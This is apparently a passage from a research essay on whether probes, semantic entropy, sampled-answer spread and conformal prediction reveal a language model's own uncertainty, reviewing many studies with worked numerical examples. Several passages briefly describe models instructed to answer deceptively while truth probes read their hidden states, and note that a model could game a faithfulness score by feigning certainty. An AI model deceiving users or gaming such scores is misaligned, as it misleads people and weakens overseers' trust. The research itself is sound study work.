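Some tests make it easy to predict errors from the question alone. If a test mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding obscure older questions that the model also gets wrong. It then compares each probe with a classifier given only features of the prompt, such as year, subject, length and keywords, and attributes only the probe's improvement over that classifier to the hidden states.

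Yuan and colleagues made this kind of comparison using only the first step of the model's reasoning. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on the words in that step. They interpret the gap of about 0.20 as knowledge that the model conceals. But the hidden state also reflects the question, which the first step may barely mention, so part of the gap could come from information about the problem's difficulty. A classifier that weighs individual words also misses much of a text's meaning.

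In Kirin's results, whether a probe beats a classifier that reads the text depends on which classifier is used. Kirin studied a small model that runs the same layers four times for every token, and took the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic questions, excluding cases where it had already stated an answer. A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right, while a word-based classifier scored 0.641. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same text, scored 0.770, but its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin graded the first final answer in each response instead of the last. A second fine-tuned reader scored only 0.552.

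In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested probes on long reasoning about hard mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They decided in advance that a probe would have to beat the best text-based method by at least 0.05 AUROC. The probe scored 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and where its final answer appeared, scored 0.78 and 0.77, so the probe's lead was real but smaller than the required margin.

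The model's output probabilities can perform as well as a probe. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested code-writing models on problems that they solved in some attempts and failed in others. In one model, the probe scored 0.842 and the entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.838. In another, the probe scored 0.677, while the probability the model gave its own code scored 0.703. Tools that describe hidden states in more detail do not necessarily help either. *Would this change your answer?* found that three such tools did not help an outside model predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour any better than reading the transcript did.

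If a probe does only as well as a reader with access to just the text, it adds little practical value. But that result doesn't rule out uncertainty in the model. A model in doubt may write hesitantly, so the probe and the reader could be detecting the same doubt, one in the model's activations and the other in its text.

Another result of Subhnil and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that probes read the model's confidence. They distinguished wrong solutions that a single step had made irrecoverable from near misses, which the model could still have corrected at any point they checked. At 8 billion parameters, their main probe gave 81% of the irrecoverable solutions a confidence of at least 0.5, but only 47% of the near misses. A second probe used the same hidden states but was trained differently, and it tended to score the near misses higher. The chance that an irrecoverable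 solution scored higher than a near miss was 0.76 with the first probe and 0.40 with the second. The two designs differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But both orderings came from the same hidden states, so at least one of them reflects the probe's training more than any single confidence of the model.

### Would another model's hidden states do as well?

Xiao and colleagues' work on Generalized Correctness Models suggested that a model has little information about its own correctness that other models can't infer. *Masked by Consensus* tests the same idea with probes. It records the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B at the end of each question, before any answer, and trains probes to predict whether a given model will answer correctly. The probes use that model's own hidden states, those of another model, or the output of an embedding model, which turns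 text into a list of numbers but doesn't generate text. The paper calls the advantage of a model's own states over the best outside source the premium gap.

Three of the five datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). On the full test sets, outside probes did about as well as self-probes for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. Gemma's states predicted Gemma's factual answers better than the other models' states did, but they were usually also the best outside source for the other two models, so the advantage may come from better representations in general.

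The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe on Llama's states can therefore use signs that Llama will be right to predict that Qwen will be right too. To remove this shortcut, the researchers kept the probes unchanged but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, self-probes did significantly better than probes on another model's states in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but not in mathematics. The table shows the gap in AUROC, averaged over layers, from a version of the experiment that also used a larger Qwen model as an outside source.

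| Whose answers | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |

The paper gives the factual gap as about 5% of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. By the same arithmetic, all nine self-probes scored between roughly 0.50 and 0.57. At the best layer the gaps are larger, up to 0.081, but the self-probes still score below 0.6. The probes therefore detect very little model-specific information on questions where only that information can help.

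Selecting questions where the models disagree could also enlarge the gap. Suppose Llama and Qwen each get 50 of 100 questions right and have the same result on 80 of them, and that a probe can predict perfectly from each model's states whether that model will be right. A probe on Llama's states can then predict Qwen's results with 80% accuracy, but it is wrong on all 20 disagreements, while a probe on Qwen's own states is always right. The gap is 20 percentage points on all questions and 100 on the disagreements. If both models' states encoded only how hard each question was, and did so equally well, the two probes would make the same predictions and the gap would be zero on both sets.

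The paper replies to a related objection, that questions on which models disagree are unusual and might favour self-probes for that reason alone. It argues that this should harm both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost much more. I don't think this settles the matter, because selecting those questions itself makes outside probes lose more, as it did in the example. But the selection misleads an outside probe only if that probe relies on information specific to its own model. The evidence that such information exists therefore still holds, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much the information would help on ordinary questions.

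The probes may detect little more than whether the model recognises a name. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. The self-probes' advantage appeared only about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers, which would fit recall that succeeds in one model and fails in another. In mathematics, the difficulty seems to lie in the structure of the problem, which any of the models can represent.

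### Comparing answers to the same question

If a probe mainly detects hard questions, it should be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Kirin tested this on 1,164 new logic questions. Across questions, token confidence combined with six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, gave an AUROC of 0.681, and hidden states alone gave 0.683. Using all of them together gave 0.734. Adding the hidden states therefore improved the AUROC by 0.053, which could be due to chance (the 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109). When the baseline was token confidence alone, hidden states had seemed to add 0.153.

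Kirin then tested the probe on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe gave the right answer a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected more than the question's difficulty. But a word-based classifier given the same 48 tokens scored 75%. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe favoured the right answer 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner, but only 52% of the time otherwise, so it may have been detecting that the model was about to rush to a conclusion. It favoured the right answer 53% of the time on grade-school mathematics problems and 57% of the time on a sister version of the model, and both results could be chance.

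Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and, where a problem had both right and wrong solutions, compared their scores. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average scores of right and wrong solutions differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below the 0.953 for solutions to different problems. The difference was a little larger in two other models, but only 0.13 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-14B. In a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the difference was in the wrong direction, but only 14 problems were usable.

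Another of their experiments fits this pattern. They had Qwen2.5-3B write 12 solutions to each problem and used the probe to choose one. The chosen solutions were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of the problems. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. Much of the probe's high AUROC therefore seems to come from distinguishing between problems rather than between solutions to the same problem.

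Researchers can also separate difficulty from error by changing the model. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) wanted to train probes for models that get nearly all available questions right, which leaves few errors for a probe to learn from. They damaged a copy of the model, for instance by making it unlearn easy science questions, and trained a probe on the copy's hidden states. On the original model, this probe was better calibrated on hard questions than a probe trained on the original with the same easy questions. The probe can't have learned which questions are hard for the original model, because it was trained only on easy ones. It could have learned to assign low confidence to science questions, which the copy had unlearned, but its calibration on easy science questions remained nearly as good. The result suggests that unfamiliarity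 looks similar in the hidden states of the damaged copy and the original, though it doesn't show that either model uses this information.

### Changing the state and watching the model

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a state is to alter it. Activation steering adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state while the model is running, and erasure removes the part of the hidden state that lies along them:

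steering: h′ = h + αŵ

erasure: h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the list of weights rescaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. Researchers compare the effect with that of random directions and check that the output still makes sense, because almost any large change to a network alters its behaviour.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to separate correct answers from common misconceptions on TruthfulQA. Steering Qwen2-7B from one extreme of the probe's direction to the other lowered its error rate from 61% to 52% (9.1 percentage points before rounding), while random directions changed it by less than one point. Steering had similar effects in five other models. They also report that erasing the direction reduced detection to chance, which shows that the probe depends on the direction. They measured only the probe's AUROC, so this result doesn't show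 whether the model depends on it too.

The steering result shows that the model uses this direction, but probably not as its confidence. Changing a model's confidence should affect whether it hedges or checks its answer, but need not make the answer more accurate, just as a student who becomes less sure of B doesn't learn from this that the answer is D. The direction may instead affect whether the model gives a true answer or a popular one.

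The detection figures raise a similar doubt. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for P(True). Cho and colleagues explain that the model confidently accepts the misconceptions, so its output reflects what it believes rather than what is correct. If so, a probe that is right where the model is wrong isn't reading that belief. It may have found a second, better-informed state, or it may have learned what misconceptions look like. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored close to chance on other datasets (0.39–0.66), which favours the second explanation. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models, so some of the information is more general. All these probes were also tested on answers that the researchers supplied, rather than answers the models had written.

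Yuan and colleagues interpret their own interventions in the opposite way, as proof that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Removing the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and asking the model to revise its solutions lowered it by 3 points. Mixing in hidden states from a correct solution reduced one model's accuracy to zero, which mainly shows that the procedure broke the model. These experiments tested whether removing a sign of error removes the error. We wouldn't expect it to, even if the model used that sign as a doubt, just as we wouldn't expect a student's algebra to improve if we took away their doubts. Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether steering made the model hedge or look for mistakes.

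*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studied a more suitable behaviour, whether a model takes back a wrong answer it has just given. It trained probes for belief on datasets unrelated to retraction. The models retracted answers when the probes indicated that the models believed those answers were wrong. Steering the models towards disbelief made them more likely to check their answers and retract them. We would expect this if the probes had found a state that the model uses as doubt. That state often conflicted with the knowledge the model showed when asked directly, so the doubt can be real and still not reflect what the model knows.

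Even when a direction has an effect, much of what the probe relies on may not contribute to it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to label statements "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits each hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's choice of word. The top features on the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the model's outputs, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had the larger effect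 on the probe's own output.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered whether something was true with perfect accuracy, but small amounts of steering didn't change the model's answers. This null result also needs care, because the model never answered truthfully in those episodes before steering, so the experiment could have detected only an increase in truthful answers.

### What would count as reading?

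A probe can read the model's own uncertainty without passing all of these controls. It must do better on new questions than a probe trained on shuffled labels, since otherwise it has found nothing. It needs to beat text readers and probes of other models' hidden states only to support the stronger claim that the model has privileged access. To support the weaker claim that it reads the model's own uncertainty, the probe should separate right from wrong answers to the same question, at least where the model could tell them apart. Steering along the probe's direction should also change how much the model hedges, checks or retracts. This effect should be larger than that of random directions and leave the output coherent.

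In the most complete attempt so far, *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for a belief-like state, which are accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. It tests probes on whole hidden states and on single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Large models met the accuracy condition well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results were most encouraging for single heads.

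This is good evidence that some models have belief-like states about what is true, but weaker evidence about confidence in their own answers. First, as Keeling and Street noted, such a state need not come in degrees, and moderate coherence leaves it unclear whether the probe's 0.7 and 0.9 represent different strengths of belief or only different distances from a boundary. Second, believing that a drug is safe is different from estimating how likely one is to be right about it.

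A probe can predict errors very well and still fail the test of use, because a network stores information for purposes other than judging its answers. It needs the topic, names and style of a text to predict the next word, and all of these are related to how often it is wrong. A probe can add several of them together in a combination that no later layer computes. The 62% that the app's probe shows for the pharmacology answer could then be right even if the model had represented only that the drug's name was rare.

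## Does the spread of sampled answers measure what a model believes?

Calibrators and probes learn from graded answers, so part of the confidence they produce comes from an answer key. Sampling doesn't need one, so the spread of answers may seem to come from the model alone. By the law of large numbers, with enough samples, the frequency of each response converges to the probability with which the model produces it. Some researchers treat the spread as a direct measure of belief. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), for example, write in *SePer* that the frequency of responses converges to "the model's belief distribution", but it takes a further argument to show that these probabilities are beliefs.

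### How semantic entropy works

Suppose the app asks for a drug's name without listing any options, and the model responds ten times in slightly different words. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the responses by meaning before measuring their spread. Two responses usually belong in the same group if they entail each other, meaning that the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) gives the example of "Water is vital to human survival" and "Humans must have water to survive". The responses "warfarin" and "warfarin, taken once a day" name the same drug but fail this test, because the first could be true and the second false.

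When seven of the ten responses name one drug, two name another and one names a third, the shares are the same as in the earlier example of Paris, Rome and Berlin, and so is the entropy:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten responses differed, the entropy would be 2.30.

A second model usually judges entailment, and its judgments affect the entropy. If it mistakenly merged the two smaller groups, the entropy would fall to 0.61. If it split the seven matching responses into groups of four and three because some included a dose, the entropy would rise to 1.28. Liu adds that a language model used as the judge is itself random, and that in the original procedure the groups could depend on the order in which it compared the responses.

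The number of samples matters too. Cho and colleagues drew only five responses per question. A model that gives its most common answer 70% of the time will give it all five times in about 17% of runs, and the measured entropy will then be zero.

### The temperature objection

Keeling and Street object that the spread also depends on the sampling temperature, which the user chooses. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2.

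| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Someone who took these frequencies as the model's credence would conclude that it was 94%, 80% or 67% sure, although its weights are the same in every row. Top-p sampling can distort the spread even more, because it draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. With p = 0.75, that set contains only the first answer, so the model would give it every time.

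Keeling and Street also suggest the reply that a temperature of 1 is not arbitrary, because it is normally the temperature used in training, and that setting p to 1 leaves every token available. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) supports this choice of temperature by showing mathematically that if a model has learned the true distribution of its training text, sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces that distribution. Any other temperature distorts it, unless all the possible texts are equally likely or one is certain.

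However, this reply recovers a distribution of texts. If 30% of the people who write about a drug repeat a myth about it, a perfectly trained base model will repeat the myth in about 30% of its samples, whether or not anything in its hidden states marks the myth as false. The reply is also weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning, because a model earns the most reward by always giving the answer that is most often right.

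Even granting that a temperature of 1 is special, Keeling and Street find no mechanism by which a model's credences would be reflected in how often it gives each answer. People have no such mechanism for most questions, since someone who is only 62% sure of B will still answer B every time.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of why base models are calibrated comes closest to supplying a mechanism, because it assumes that the model can predict its own answers before it starts writing, or could learn to with a little extra training. But the theory doesn't require the model to predict whether those answers are right, or to use its predictions when it decides whether to look something up.

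A temperature of 1 has some practical support. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.25 to 2 on questions about images and found that most sampling measures worked best near 1. But the test compared the measures with graded answers, so it shows the temperature at which they best predict errors, not the one that reveals what the model believes.

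### Consistent errors

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's default response and 15 sampled responses all have the same incorrect meaning. They tested four models on science and trivia questions. Semantic entropy separated correct answers from inconsistent errors well, with AUROCs of 0.82–0.92, but its AUROCs for self-consistent errors were only 0.36–0.54.

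The second result almost follows from the definition, which selects errors on which the samples agree. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes agreement more likely than at 1. With the 0.8/0.2 split above, all 15 samples would give the first answer in 40% of runs at 0.5, but in less than 4% at 1. Some of their self-consistent errors would probably have shown disagreement at the higher temperature.

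Models can repeatedly give the same wrong answer across samples, and this problem does not seem to go away as they improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions on which at least 80% of its samples agreed. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents repeated 50 tasks. GPT-5 was consistently wrong on 19 of them, and agents tended to converge on the same faulty fix. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used questions from a law school admission test. The best models made few errors on a 77-question exam, and those errors were identical in all five samples. But strong models also make inconsistent errors. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, a majority vote over five samples corrected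 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 errors.

Step-by-step reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Each model answered every question eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two of its wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, would match. For the smaller model, reasoning raised the average from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on four-option science questions. The chance rose in all ten combinations of model and test. It also rose when the comparison was limited to questions with at least two errors in both conditions, in all nine combinations that had enough such questions. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so majority voting did not become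 less useful overall.

These results show that agreement is weak evidence of correctness on some kinds of question. Agreement could still be a good measure of belief, since a model that has firmly learned a wrong dose should repeat it every time. When Cho and colleagues tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, its AUROC was only 0.58, as one would expect if the model confidently accepts the misconceptions that the benchmark tests.

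The results of Tan and colleagues contain a possible sign that a model can doubt an answer even when its samples all agree. On trivia questions, P(True) separated Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers from its self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.45 for semantic entropy. The model tended to give a lower probability of being true to wrong answers it had repeated 15 times out of 15 than to correct ones. In the other combinations of model and dataset, P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75. The model may have formed this doubt only when asked to check the answer, but the samples alone gave no sign that it could.

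### Spread without doubt

Some questions have many good answers. If a model is asked ten times to name a drug that lowers blood pressure, it might name five different drugs twice each. The entropy would be 1.61, the highest possible for five groups, although the model might have no doubt that all five drugs lower blood pressure.

Dai and colleagues give the example of a question about whom Einstein worked with in 1933, and want answers naming two different people to count as the same correct answer. Their own rule of mutual entailment would treat these answers as different, since working with one person doesn't entail working with the other. When a question has several reference answers, they average the model's probability over them. A model that divided all its responses evenly among five distinct correct answers would therefore get a "belief" of only 0.2.

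Spread can also come from differences between runs that each end in certainty. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna of repeated answers to hard science questions. The model was as confident in samples that disagreed with the majority as in those that agreed, with a median lead over the next option of 20.5 in log-probability, or odds of several hundred million to one. If seven such runs end in B and three in D, the 70% for B describes the set of runs, not how sure the model is at the end of any one of them. It may also describe the model before it begins to reason, but only if something in the model at that point represents how the runs are likely to end.

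### Doubt without spread

Suppose a bag contains 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and someone asks a model which colour the next ball will be. A model that understands the odds and gives its best guess should say red every time. Its sampled answers then have an entropy of zero, although its credence in red should be 0.7.

Post-trained models often favour one option even when told to choose at random. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit and 31% on another, while its base version put between 5% and 14% on each digit. They also told Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. In 1,024 separate calls, it chose one server 70% of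 the time and another 30%, and almost never chose the other two. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choice were random.

The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the distributions they had to sample from. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found a similar gap with biased coins. A model could infer a coin's bias from a series of tosses, but when told to produce tosses with a given bias, it produced too many of one outcome. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 10, and the samples never matched the target.

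These experiments show that a model's answer frequencies can be far from odds that it represents correctly. But they asked the model to choose random digits, which is a different task from answering factual questions, so they don't measure its credences about drugs or capital cities.

### Word entropy and the evidence

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, compared a model's uncertainty with a target known in advance. Dixon simulated 520 cases in which evidence bore on three possible states, and calculated the exact probability of each state given the evidence. Two small OpenAI models read the evidence and chose among three responses, one for each state. Dixon recorded the probability of each response, which its frequency would approach over many samples at a temperature of 1.

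The entropy of these raw probabilities was almost uncorrelated with the entropy of the correct ones (about −0.001). Dixon used 240 of the cases to fit a correction to the ratios between the probabilities. On new cases, the entropy of the corrected probabilities had a correlation of 0.742 with the target.

The raw probabilities must therefore have contained useful information that their entropy did not reflect. A constant bias is enough to cause this. Suppose there are two states, and the model's log-odds for the first track the evidence exactly, except that they are always 3 too high. When the evidence supports a probability of 50%, the model gives 95%, and when the evidence supports 5%, it gives 51%. Its entropy is therefore lower in the first case, when it should be higher.

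The experiment does not show that the models believed something other than what their word probabilities suggested, because the target was what the evidence supported, and a model could have misread the evidence. Dixon disclaims access to a model's "true belief". But anyone who wants to use raw entropy to measure how uncertain a model is about the world needs to show that it works for the task at hand. In this task, it failed completely until someone who knew the right probabilities corrected it.

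### Scoring a model's words against its samples

Research on "faithful" uncertainty asks whether models' words match their own uncertainty, rather than their accuracy. This requires a measure of that uncertainty, and Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, use agreement between responses. They split a response into separate assertions and generate 20 further responses to the same question. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether each of the 20 supports an assertion (scored 0), contradicts it (1) or does neither (0.5). It also rates how decisively the original response makes the assertion, from 0 to 1. Then

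intrinsic confidence = 1 − average score over the 20 responses

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence| over the assertions

Suppose the app's model writes "The drug is warfarin", and of the 20 further responses, 12 support this, 4 contradict it and 4 do neither. The average score is 0.3, so the intrinsic confidence is 0.7. If the judge rates the plain statement as fully decisive, the statement's faithfulness is also 0.7. A hedged version with a decisiveness of 0.7 would have a faithfulness of 1.

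Liu and colleagues score a model on a whole dataset by giving equal weight to each level of intrinsic confidence, so a model that is always fully decisive gets about 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models they tested averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. MetaFaith is their method for writing prompts that improve these scores, for example by describing the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty. It raised average scores by up to 0.30, and human raters preferred responses to its prompts over responses to a simple instruction 83% of the time.

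All of these scores assume that agreement between responses measures the model's uncertainty, and that assumption is weakly supported. Liu and colleagues rejected other measures after preliminary experiments because they poorly matched the decisiveness of the models' words. But a poor match could also mean that the words were unfaithful, which is what the measure was needed to test. They also report using beam search to generate the 20 responses, which ordinarily looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing texts at random. If one text had a probability of 90% and 19 conflicting texts shared the other 10%, counting all 20 equally would give the first an intrinsic confidence of 0.05. They did not study how temperature affects the scores.

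If the assumption fails, the scores can reward the wrong behaviour. A model with a credence of 0.7 in warfarin might write "probably warfarin" every time. All 20 responses would support the assertion, so its intrinsic confidence would be 1. If "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.7, this honest answer would get a faithfulness of 0.7, and the model could raise its score to 1 by claiming to be certain. On the blood-pressure question, a model that is sure of every drug it names, but names a different one each time, would instead get a higher score for hedging.

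The results can still be useful as a measure of whether a model's wording indicates to users how likely the model is to repeat its answer. Without special prompts, the wording mostly doesn't. A student deciding whether to rely on the app would benefit from knowing that the model contradicts itself in 4 of 20 attempts, whatever it believes. But variation between answers is not enough to show that the wording is dishonest, which would require evidence that the model had a doubt and left it out.

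## What does a conformal guarantee say about the model's self-knowledge?

Unlike a calibrator, a probe or a count of sampled answers, a conformal wrapper guarantees how often its lists contain the correct answer, as long as new questions resemble the ones used for tuning. But the proof of this guarantee assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee supports only limited conclusions about it, even when the system appears to know where its knowledge ends because it lists one option for some questions and three for others.

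### How the wrapper builds a set

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose the developers of the student's app want sets that contain the correct option 90% of the time. They take four steps:

1. They choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when an option seems to fit the question badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the option.
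2. They collect 99 questions with known answers, the calibration set, and compute the score of the correct option for each.
3. They sort these scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n questions and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new question, they list every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.88, the app lists every option with a probability of at least 0.12. If the model gives B 0.70, D 0.20, A 0.06 and C 0.04, the app lists B and D.

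The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 questions (99 old and one new) was equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same pool is enough to satisfy this. If there are no ties, the correct option's score on the new question is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set contains the correct option exactly when that score is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

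The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. An app tuned on one set of 99 questions will typically have a long-run rate between about 84% and 95%, according to a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 88–92%.

The wrapper uses only the order of the scores. If the developers first apply the same increasing function to every score, such as one that corrects each 0.95 to 0.62, the threshold moves too and the sets stay the same.

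### Random scores meet the guarantee too

Now suppose the developers remove the model and give every option a random number between 0 and 1 as its score. The new question's correct option still has a random rank among the 100 scores, so the sets still contain it 90% of the time. The threshold will be around 0.9, and each of the four options has a 90% chance of falling below it. The sets therefore contain 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 options on average.

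Angelopoulos and Bates use random scores to explain how the guarantee can hold for an arbitrarily bad model. Coverage of 90% is possible whether or not the model has any knowledge of pharmacology, and even without a model. It is evidence that the developers followed the procedure on suitable data, but it provides no information about the model's self-knowledge.

The size of the sets is more informative. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) measured set size for three small open models with a 95% coverage target. At that target, random scores would give sets averaging 3.8 of the four options. They compared the models' own probabilities with a score learned by a small network. Much like a probe, the network read the model's logits and hidden state and was trained on graded questions.

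| Model and test | Accuracy | Average set, model's probabilities | Average set, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, MMLU | 64.0% | 2.56 | 2.53 |
| Phi-3, MMLU | 70.3% | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Gemma-2, MMLU | 67.6% | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Llama-3, TruthfulQA | 54.4% | 3.34 | 2.69 |
| Phi-3, TruthfulQA | 69.9% | 2.85 | 2.53 |
| Gemma-2, TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 2.74 | 1.88 |

(Coverage was between 94% and 97% in every case except Llama-3 with the learned score on TruthfulQA, where it was 92.4%.)

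Llama-3's probabilities did only a little better than random scores on TruthfulQA. On an easier test, choosing the right software tool for a task, its prediction sets averaged 1.17 options. Angelopoulos and Bates write that the size of a set indicates the model's certainty, but the table shows that set size also depends on the score. Gemma-2's sets on TruthfulQA shrank by almost a third when the researchers changed the score but kept the same model.

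A large set can come even from a model that seems almost certain. The app's model gave B a probability of 0.95 and each other option a little under 0.02, but it was right only 62% of the time at that level. If every question looked like this, the correct option would score about 0.98 in 38% of the calibration questions. The threshold would then also be about 0.98, and every set would contain all four options.

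Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that Mistral-7B gave the correct option a probability below 0.001 on about a fifth of their questions. To reach 90% coverage, the conformal wrapper had to keep every option with a probability of at least 0.000025, or one in 40,000. It would be odd to call a model undecided between two options when it gave one of them so small a chance. The wide prediction sets make up for the model's confident errors and needn't reflect any doubt in the model.

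Better evidence comes from how set size varies between questions. Random scores also produce sets of different sizes, but the larger sets don't correspond to the harder questions. If the app lists one option where the model tends to be right and three where it tends to be wrong, the score carries information about the model's errors, which is discrimination again, measured by set size. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage separately for small and large sets, since variation in size alone proves little. A very small set can also reflect uncertainty. If the threshold is a probability of 0.6 and no option reaches it, the set is empty even though the model's probabilities are unusually spread out.

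### Coverage on average and for each question

Suppose 90% of the students' questions are about common drugs and 10% are about rare ones. If the app's sets always contain the correct answer for common drugs and never for rare ones, their coverage is 90%, as promised, but they are useless to a student who asks about a rare drug. Angelopoulos and Bates use a similar example to distinguish marginal coverage, which is an average over all questions, from conditional coverage, which has to hold for each question.

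Self-knowledge would have to be about particular questions, so conditional coverage is the more relevant property. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that no wrapper can guarantee it for all possible data without making its prediction sets uninformative. The proof applies when questions are so varied that no exact question is likely to recur.

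A wrapper that guarantees 90% coverage for every question can do no better than random scores. Suppose a second world differs from ours only in that one question, chosen arbitrarily, comes up once in a billion times, always with C as the correct answer. The calibration questions will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the wrapper will treat that question the same way in both. To meet its guarantee in the second world, it must list C at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to A, B and D, so the sets for that question must contain at least 3.6 options on average, as they would with random scores.

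Developers can still guarantee coverage for groups they name in advance by setting a separate threshold for each group. For a 10% error rate, each group needs at least nine graded questions of its own, because with fewer the wrapper has to list every possible answer.

### Answers in free text

An open-ended question has no fixed list of options. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to handle this. Developers can restrict the model to a fixed list of answers, use the calibration data to decide when to stop drawing samples, or delete doubtful claims from a long answer.

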